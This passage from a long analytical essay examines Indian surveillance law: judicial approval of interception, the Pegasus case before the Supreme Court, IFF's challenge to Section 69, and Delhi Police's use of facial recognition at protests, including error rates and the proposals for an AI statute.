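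Requiring a judge's approval for interception need not delay urgent investigations, such as the search for a kidnapped child. The current rules already let an agency start intercepting in an emergency and get approval later, and a judge could give that approval as easily as the Home Secretary.

The number of orders is a more serious problem, because judges have limited time too. If a judge spent half an hour on each order, reviewing the 2014 orders would have taken 21 to 26 full-time judges. India could assign that many, although its courts are already badly backlogged. A judge would also hear only from the agency, and might come to approve almost everything. Judicial approval would probably help most by making agencies justify their requests to someone outside the government, which might lead them to make fewer.

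Kakkar and colleagues also recommend regularly publishing the total number of interception and monitoring actions. IFF had asked for the central government's totals for 2016 to 2018, but the government refused, citing national security. A national total seems unlikely to warn a suspect, and the home ministry's own disclosure in 2014 makes the refusal harder to defend.

Bhandari's third proposal is a statute for the intelligence agencies. The Intelligence Bureau traces its origin to a British government order of 1887, and the Research and Analysis Wing, which handles foreign intelligence, to a government order of 1968. No law makes either agency answer to Parliament, whereas the American, British and German agencies all have a statutory basis. In 2011 Manish Tewari, a Congress party member of Parliament, introduced a bill to regulate the agencies, create an ombudsman and forbid them to work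 for the benefit of a political party, but it lapsed. Agencies need to keep their sources and operations secret, but a law can define their duties without exposing either. Bhandari told Scroll.in that the aim was minimum accountability to Parliament, not "public transparency".

Finally, Bhandari wants courts to exclude evidence from hacking or improper surveillance. Indian courts generally admit relevant evidence even if the police obtained it illegally, which she argues removes much of the incentive to follow interception rules. Victims seldom learn about surveillance before a trial, so exclusion may be the only consequence an agency faces.

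The legal argument for this change is promising but incomplete. The leading decision on illegally obtained evidence, *Pooran Mal*, relied on *M.P. Sharma*, which the Court overruled on privacy in *Puttaswamy*. Kakkar and colleagues say this undermines *Pooran Mal*, but the nine judges did not overrule it, so trial courts still have to follow it. Excluding reliable evidence may also let a guilty person go free because an officer broke the rules. Parliament could reduce that risk by letting judges weigh how serious the breach was, as courts in some other countries do.

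These remedies mostly assume that surveillance starts with a named suspect. Kakkar and colleagues also examined two newer systems that may not start with one. The Central Monitoring System lets agencies intercept communications without the phone company's help, so nobody outside the government is involved. NETRA scans internet traffic for words such as "bomb". The government says that existing statutes cover both systems. Kakkar and colleagues doubt this because those statutes require specific and targeted orders. They recommend that Parliament authorise such systems by law before agencies use them. Little is publicly known about either system, so their claim about NETRA in particular is tentative.

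### The Pegasus case in the Supreme Court

In the August 2021 essay, Bhandari wrote that victims of Pegasus could complain to the police, but that an investigation was unlikely to get far and would not compensate them. Bhandari thought the courts offered more, because they could order the government to produce its records or set up an independent investigation.

Bhandari was also a lawyer in the case. The Supreme Court of India's *Record of Proceedings* (2021) for 13 September lists Bhandari among the counsel in two petitions brought by journalists who said they were victims of Pegasus. Rakesh Dwivedi, a senior advocate for one group, told the judges that the case would have ended if the government had sworn that it had not used malware or spied on the journalists without authority.

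The government instead filed a short "limited affidavit" that denied all the allegations in general terms and said that giving details would help terrorist groups. It offered to appoint its own committee of experts rather than give those details. The petitioners' lawyers replied that they were not asking for information that would endanger national security.

On 27 October 2021, three judges of the Supreme Court of India rejected the government's position in *Manohar Lal Sharma v. Union of India*. They accepted that courts should be cautious about national security and that some facts must stay secret, but they required the government to justify secrecy on affidavit and denied it "a free pass every time the spectre of 'national security' is raised". They also refused to let the government choose the investigators, since it was one of the parties accused.

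The judges appointed a committee of three technical experts, supervised by R.V. Raveendran, a retired Supreme Court judge. The committee had to find out whether anyone had used Pegasus on Indians' devices, whether any Indian government body had bought it, and under what law any official had used it. The judges also asked for recommendations on surveillance law and on how people could complain about illegal surveillance. These questions closely matched Bhandari's, although many petitioners and their lawyers had raised similar ones.

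An important weakness of the order was that it did not make the Cabinet Secretary answer on affidavit. Shyam Divan, who represented another alleged victim, had asked for this, but the judges declined because they thought it would only cause more delay. They told the central and state governments to help the committee, but the central government did not cooperate, as Editorji's *SC-appointed Pegasus probe panel* reported when the judges discussed the findings in August 2022.

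The committee examined 29 phones and found malware on five. Roy, in *No Pegasus spyware found in 29 mobile phones*, wrote that the malware was not Pegasus, while Supreme Court Observer says only that the committee did not confirm that it was. Failing to identify Pegasus does not rule it out. Tests on 29 phones also could not show whether the government had bought the spyware, and the committee had little chance of finding out without the government's cooperation.

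One part of the committee's report suggested changes to the law, but the Court kept the report sealed. The judges planned to hear the case again after four weeks, according to SCC Online (2022). The report was still sealed when Justices Surya Kant and N.K. Singh heard the case on 29 April 2025.

By then an American court had held NSO Group liable in a case brought by WhatsApp. Open's *The Return of Pegasus* reports that 100 of the 1,223 targets in WhatsApp's breakdown were in India, second only to Mexico. This is strong evidence that someone used Pegasus against people in India, but it does not identify the customer, although NSO says it sells only to governments.

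Kapil Sibal asked the judges to give victims the relevant parts of the report, with sensitive material removed, and Divan asked them to release all of it. Justice Kant refused to publish anything that affected national security, but suggested that individuals could ask whether the committee had found spyware on their own phones and get a yes or no answer. That would be better than nothing, but a journalist who got a yes would still not know who was responsible, and a yes or no answer may not be possible if the committee found malware it could not identify.

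Justice Kant also said there was nothing wrong with a state using spyware, and that the concern was whom it targeted. According to NDTV, the judges said they would look into its use against members of civil society. The Solicitor General, Tushar Mehta, replied that terrorists have no right to privacy. His reply does not address the use of spyware against journalists whom nobody has accused of terrorism. Justice Kant's remark also does not address Bhandari's earlier question of whether any Indian statute authorises spyware. He made the remark during a hearing, however, and it does not bind later courts.

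In a 2023 case about the news channel MediaOne, the Court criticised the routine use of sealed documents and told judges to consider redactions or summaries first. In *Sealed cover justice*, a September 2026 column, Mohananey questions whether the Court has treated secrecy consistently, citing Pegasus as one example.

The case was due back in court on 30 July 2025. The Supreme Court of India's *Office Report* (2025), dated the day before, notes that nobody had filed further documents, although in April the judges had given Sibal two weeks to do so. It is unclear whether the July hearing took place. There is no sign that the Court has since decided the case or released the committee's report.

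### IFF's challenge to Section 69

IFF's lawsuit predates the Pegasus case and is broader, because it challenges the surveillance law itself. In December 2018, the home ministry named ten agencies that could intercept, monitor and decrypt information under Section 69. IFF challenged that notification along with Section 69 and the 2009 rules, and on 14 January 2019 the Supreme Court asked the government to respond, according to the Internet Freedom Foundation (2019). Scroll.in described Bhandari as a party to the case, but One Law Street lists the petitioners as IFF and Raman Jit Singh Chima.

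In its petition, IFF asks whether a system with such broad powers and so few safeguards can pass the proportionality test. PUCL, which brought the 1997 case, filed a related challenge that also covers the Telegraph Act and Rule 419A, as Countercurrents (2019) reported. The new telecommunications law has since made that part of PUCL's case out of date, and PUCL would need to update it to challenge the current rules. Section 69, IFF's main target, is still in force.

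Business Standard reported that the government had responded to the petitions by March 2019. Bhandari wrote in August 2021 that both sides had finished their written arguments but the Court had not yet held a substantive hearing. The 2023 study still described the surveillance provisions as under challenge, and the Court does not appear to have issued a judgment since.

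## Police facial recognition and the regulation of AI

Police cameras with facial recognition scan everyone who walks past, whereas an interception order is supposed to have a particular target. No Indian statute specifies when the police may use facial recognition.

Bhandari has written less about police facial recognition and AI regulation than about Aadhaar or interception. Her 2020 essay *Facial Recognition* is about the risks of big tech in police work. She and Anushka Jain later wrote a chapter, *Use of AI and technology in law enforcement*, published in Bolia and Surya Prakash's collection *Technology and Analytics for Law & Justice* (2024). They wrote it after July 2022 but before Parliament passed the DPDP Act. Bhandari does not appear to have commented publicly on the large police deployment of July 2026, so the chapter's arguments can only be tested against it.

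### How the police match a face

Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a set of measurements and scores how closely they resemble those of another face. A pension office can confirm a claimant's identity by comparing their face with one stored photograph. Police searching a crowd compare each face with every face in a database. The software then lists the likeliest matches, and an officer decides whether any of them is right. Poor light, distance and a bad camera make the scores less reliable.

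The police also choose a threshold, the score above which the software reports a match. Lowering it finds more of the people they are looking for, but also flags more strangers who resemble them.

In a large crowd, even a low false-match rate can make most alerts wrong. Suppose 100,000 people who are not on the watchlist pass a camera, and the software wrongly flags 0.1% of them. The police get about 100 false alerts. If the crowd also includes ten wanted people and the software spots nine, only nine of the 109 alerts are right, or about 8%. A higher match threshold might cut the false-match rate to 0.01% but find only seven of the ten. The police would then get ten false alerts instead of 100, but miss three wanted people instead of one.

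A longer watchlist also produces more false matches. If each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, and the comparisons are independent, a list of 20,000 faces would wrongly flag about 2,000 people in the same crowd. A list of 350,000 would wrongly flag about 29,500. According to The News Minute's *Explained*, a senior officer said in 2025 that Delhi's database held over 20,000 known criminals, while a trade publication later put it at about 350,000 records.

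Delhi Police treat a similarity of 80% or more as a match. They disclosed this in July 2022, after the Central Information Commission told them to answer a request from one of the chapter's two authors. The police call anything below 80% a "false positive", but may still pursue it if they find "corroborative evidence". The Hindu's *Delhi Police’s use of facial recognition technology* notes that the police have not explained why they chose 80%.

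Bhandari and Jain conclude that a positive result has a "20 per cent margin of error", but this does not follow from an 80% similarity threshold. A similarity score is the software's measure of how alike two images are. Depending on the crowd and the database, matches above 80% could be wrong one time in ten or nine times in ten. Only testing can show the actual error rate, and Delhi Police do not seem to have published a test that measures it.

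### Legal authority

Bhandari and Jain's main legal objection is that no statute authorises the police to use facial recognition, so it fails the first part of the proportionality test. Their example is the national system that the home ministry planned in 2019 to match crime scene images against police records across the country. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Landscape of Facial Recognition Technologies in India*, the shift from checking individual identities to mass identification began with that project. When IFF sent a legal notice asking what law allowed the system, the ministry cited a 2009 Cabinet note. Bhandari and Jain reply that a Cabinet note is at best a record of procedure, which the government can change at will.

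Delhi's system has an equally weak legal basis. In 2025 the home ministry told Parliament that the Delhi Police operate the system under the force's own order of 9 June 2022, which allows officers to identify "suspected individuals or known criminals".

They have since offered a better argument, telling the Supreme Court in August 2026 that the National Crime Records Bureau already holds the biometrics of people with criminal records, in compliance with statute. The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act, 2022 does let the police collect and store such data. The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026) reports that A.A. Rahim, a member of Parliament from the Communist Party of India (Marxist), replies in a petition to the Court that the Act does not authorise biometric surveillance of people at a protest. Rahim seems to be right, because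 a power to keep a suspect's photograph does not obviously include a power to scan a student's face and compare it with that photograph.

Bhandari and Jain feared that the 2022 Act would supply the databases for police AI, because it covers people accused of or detained for breaking any law and allows their data to be kept for decades. Two university students have asked the Delhi High Court to strike down the Act, according to the OECD's *Delhi High Court Reviews Legal Challenge to AI-Enabled Biometric Data Collection* (2026).

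Facial recognition differs in scale from an officer recognising a wanted man at a rally, so the police would have trouble arguing that it too needs no statute. An officer remembers a limited number of faces, while Delhi's system can reportedly process nearly a million records in 200 milliseconds. In *Puttaswamy*, the Supreme Court also reaffirmed an older ruling, *Malak Singh*, that the police may not extend surveillance to people outside the categories the law recognises. The objection about legal authority is therefore the strongest in the chapter, and it still largely applies. Bhandari and Jain also complained that India had no data protection law; it now has one, but the government can exempt police bodies from it.

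### Reusing data for new purposes

Delhi Police first acquired facial recognition software to find missing children, with the approval of the Delhi High Court. On 22 December 2019 they used the same software to screen the crowd at a rally held by Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Eastern Eye's *Use of facial recognition in Delhi rally sparks privacy fears* describes this as the first such use at an Indian political rally. The Indian Express found in 2019 that the police were also searching a set of images of "rabble-rousers and miscreants", compiled from protest footage.

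The police expanded their use of facial recognition again after the Delhi riots of 2020. The police commissioner said officers had identified 137 people by matching footage with criminal records, and more than 94 with the help of driving licence photographs and other information. The home minister, Amit Shah, told Parliament the software had recognised over 1,900 faces. Neither said how many of these identifications proved correct.

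The police have a good justification here, because rioting is a serious crime and they had video of it. Searching for a particular person filmed attacking someone is much easier to defend than scanning a crowd in case a suspect is there. Using driving licence photographs is harder to justify, because it means the police check every licensed driver as a possible suspect.

Bhandari and Jain recount the change of purpose at Delhi Police but make no separate argument about reuse. Bhandari had made one earlier in the Pune paper, *Civil liberty in the Age of Digitalisation (Privacy)*, which says that an agency that collects or intercepts data should not disclose them to any other body without a judicial warrant. The paper is about electronic surveillance and does not discuss facial recognition, but the rule would suit licence photographs well. It would not have stopped the riot investigation, because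 detectives could have shown a judge the footage and asked to search the licence records for the people in it.

### Error and bias

The chapter's figures on accuracy are alarming but old. Delhi Police told the High Court that their system was 2% accurate. The figure fell below 1% in 2019, when the Ministry of Women and Child Development reported that the system could not distinguish boys from girls. Bhandari and Jain do not explain how accuracy was measured. They also assume that Indian police cannot have better technology than the FBI, whose system they put at 86% accuracy. This assumption is weak because police forces buy commercial software and can replace it as it improves. Delhi opened a new AI command centre in February 2026.

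The new system had its first big public test that July, when young people led by the Cockroach Janta Party protested at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's main protest site, over leaked exam papers. Roy reports in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* that the police told the Supreme Court the software had identified 2,873 people with criminal records there between 20 and 26 July, 92 of them linked to more than ten cases each. The police called this a "legitimate and proportionate" way to keep order and prevent crime.

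OECD's *Delhi Police Facial Recognition System Misidentifies Jailed Individuals at Protest* (2026) records that at least 25 of those people were in jail at the time. According to Civilsdaily, an exam-coaching site, these cases were found by checking police, prison and court records for 205 of the people flagged. That is an error rate of at least 12% among those checked. The true rate for that group could be much higher, because someone who was at home that day may have no proof of it. It is unclear how the 205 were chosen, so the figure cannot simply be applied to all 2,873.

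The police answer that officers verify a match in the field before acting on it. They also said that a special team would examine only people with records of serious offences such as murder and rape, according to Madhyamam's *Delhi Police tells SC facial recognition used only to catch ‘criminals’*. These safeguards would prevent many wrongful arrests if officers followed them. Civilsdaily reports that the Supreme Court quashed the police cases arising from the protests but still let the government proceed against the 2,873 people on the list.

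An earlier case gives some reason to doubt that officers always verify a match properly. In an investigation by The Wire for the Pulitzer Center, a defence lawyer described a man accused over the 2020 riots whom the police had "identified" with facial recognition. The lawyer said that the prosecution never disclosed the method. A defence lawyer is not neutral, but the court record should show whether the prosecution disclosed it.

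Bhandari and Jain argue that bias in police facial recognition comes from both the software and the databases. American studies have found that the software makes more mistakes with some races and with women, and an Indian audit found commercial systems biased against minority groups. The databases are skewed because Indian police have watched poor areas and some communities more closely than others. Even a perfectly accurate system would keep finding people from heavily policed communities, because their photographs are the ones on file.

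Police in Hyderabad, who were building a centre able to process footage from up to 600,000 cameras, stopped the activist S.Q. Masood during a pandemic lockdown, made him remove his mask and photographed him without giving a reason. Masood told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that, as a Muslim who works with minorities, he feared a wrong match and harassment. He sued over the use of facial recognition in Telangana state, based partly on this fear, in what The Express Tribune called the first such case in India. His fear is reasonable, but it does not show that Hyderabad's software is biased. Establishing that would require the police to publish error rates for different groups, which no Indian force seems to have done.

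### Protest and privacy in public

Bhandari and Jain argue that people have some anonymity in a large protest, and that facial recognition deters them from attending by taking it away. The Hans India's *Use of facial recognition tech during protests causes stir* provides some evidence for this. It reports that the artist Rachita Taneja covered her face with a mask, hoodie or scarf to avoid the software during the citizenship law protests that began in December 2019. But Taneja still went, and Bhandari and Jain's chapter does not measure how many Indians stay away.

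Aishe Ghosh, a former student union president, made more serious allegations about the 2026 protests. She told the Delhi High Court that police had filmed protesters continuously from a tower at Jantar Mantar, even while they ate and slept, and had threatened to send the pictures to students' parents and colleges. If this is true, the police were using the footage to frighten people, which their claim about public order does not justify.

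The government's lawyers answered that "every protest is videographed" and that claiming privacy in a public space was "ironical" (Thapliyal, 2026, *'Claim Of Privacy In Public Space Is Ironical'*). The Solicitor General, Tushar Mehta, called Ghosh's petition "luxury litigation" and noted that hundreds of protesters post their own videos. Ghosh's lawyer, Nandita Rao, relied on *Puttaswamy* (*Delhi HC Hears Arguments on Protest Surveillance, Right to Privacy*, 2026).

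Bhandari and Jain had quoted passages of that judgment in which Justice Chandrachud wrote that people do not surrender their privacy merely by being in a public place, though they may expect less of it there than at home. This contradicts the broad claim that there is no privacy in public, but the police can still argue that some filming is justified. Facial recognition also differs from ordinary filming because the software can attach a name to a protester who would usually be a stranger to whoever watches the video.

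The police say that their system does not create a profile of every protester and is not used to collect information on peaceful protesters without criminal records. Even if that is true, the software has to scan a person's face before it can tell whether they have a record. The "criminal records" also cover people the police have accused but no court has convicted.

The Supreme Court has yet to decide where the limits lie. On 3 November 2026 it issued notice on a petition against facial surveillance at designated protest sites, and Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked what expectation of privacy is reasonable in public, according to the LiveLaw reporter Debby Jain (2026), in *What Is Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy In Public Place?*. Later that month Chandrachud, by then a former Chief Justice, questioned the constitutional limits of facial recognition at a lawyers' debate that Saluja and Thyagarajan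 (2026) covered in *When does surveillance violate privacy?*

### A statute rather than a ban

Bhandari and Jain say that police AI must be regulated by technical specifications and binding legislation, both drawn up in consultation with civil society. They mention that other governments have banned or suspended police facial recognition, but they don't ask India to do either.

Rahim (2026), in *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India*, goes further on this point, asking the Court to restrain indiscriminate biometric surveillance of peaceful gatherings until Parliament passes a law that specifically authorises and regulates it. The senior advocate Menaka Guruswamy argued Rahim's case, and its demands should not be attributed to Bhandari.

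A statute alone might not be enough, because Parliament could pass a bad one. A clause letting the police scan any crowd "in the interests of public order" would supply the missing legal authority without changing what the police do at Jantar Mantar. Bhandari and Jain could still object to such a law, because the proportionality test also requires the police to show that no less restrictive method would work. They doubt that the police could easily show this. They cite a review that found the effect of cameras and facial recognition on crime inconclusive, and they know of no study that measures the effect of cameras on crime in India. Delhi's count of 2,873 matches does not fill this gap, because it does not measure crimes prevented.

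Foreign laws offer more specific models. The News Minute notes that the European Union generally prohibits live police facial recognition in public, with narrow exceptions such as finding an abducted person. Sweden limits it to serious crimes, terrorism and missing persons, and requires a prosecutor's approval first. Bhandari has long wanted judges to approve interception, so requiring their approval for live facial recognition would fit her views, although the chapter does not propose it.

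### Accountability for AI

The chapter also covers software that predicts crime or reads emotions. Delhi's CMAPS system maps crime hotspots from calls to police hotlines. Bhandari and Jain object that past crime data reflect where the police have looked as much as where crime happens, so predictions may send officers back to the same neighbourhoods. This objection is weaker for hotline calls because they come from the public, though some groups are more likely than others to call the police.

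Bhandari and Jain are most critical of emotion recognition. In January 2021, the police in Lucknow announced five cameras that would alert a police station when a woman's expression showed distress. Bhandari and Jain cite a review of more than 1,000 studies that found no reliable link between facial expressions and emotions. A camera cannot tell whether a woman is afraid of a harasser or annoyed by a late bus. They call it "dangerous" for the police to rely on such software, though the chapter does not reject any technology outright.

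Bhandari and Jain argue that companies, as well as the police, should be accountable for these systems. They point out that a pressure cooker manufacturer has to meet safety standards, while companies selling AI to the police face almost none. The role of private companies came up again in 2026, when Guruswamy told the Supreme Court that they were hosting data gathered at Jantar Mantar. Bhandari and Jain do not say who should compensate a person arrested after a false match, or how a court should divide the blame between an officer and a supplier.

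Their complaints suggest what the authorities should disclose, though they don't give a formal list. They criticise Indian suppliers such as Staqu and Innefu for revealing little about how they developed their products, and the Delhi and Kolkata police for refusing requests for information. They also fault the Lucknow police for not explaining which expressions would trigger an alert or how they would store the data. A supplier may have fair reasons to protect its source code, but those reasons hardly apply to error rates or the rules for deleting images.

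### The 2025 guidelines and a possible AI law

Bhandari and Jain think existing law is inadequate, and they reject "ethical norms and standards that are unenforceable" as a substitute. The AI governance guidelines the government issued in November 2025 consist largely of such norms. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) describes seven principles, one of which favours "innovation over restraint", and recommends new national bodies, including an AI Safety Institute. Bhandari does not appear to have commented on the guidelines.

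The arguments for this light approach are reasonable, but they concern companies rather than the police. Laws on fraud, defamation and consumer protection already cover many harms from AI, and a detailed statute could soon be out of date. Compliance also costs a start-up more, relative to its size, than it costs Google. The police, however, will not move abroad to avoid regulation, and existing law is weakest where they use AI. Someone could therefore support light regulation of industry and still want a strict statute on police facial recognition.

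The government has begun to move away from its earlier position. Its first binding rules specific to AI took effect on 20 February 2026, but CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India* explains that they cover only online intermediaries and synthetic content such as deepfakes. In March a parliamentary committee recommended that the government explore a comprehensive law against the misuse of AI, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026). A new government group will look for gaps in existing law. On 11 June the information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, indicated that the government might change its approach, as Nadkarni (2026) noted in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

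Commentators have welcomed the shift for different reasons. Jain and Tiwari (2026), in *India's AI Reckoning*, want a comprehensive law that protects workers and makes India less exposed to geopolitical shocks. A law with those aims could omit police surveillance or exempt it, as the DPDP Act allows. The government does not appear to have published a bill yet. In October, McConvey (2026) reported in *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions* that Delhi Police are planning riot vans equipped with AI and a larger network of facial recognition cameras.
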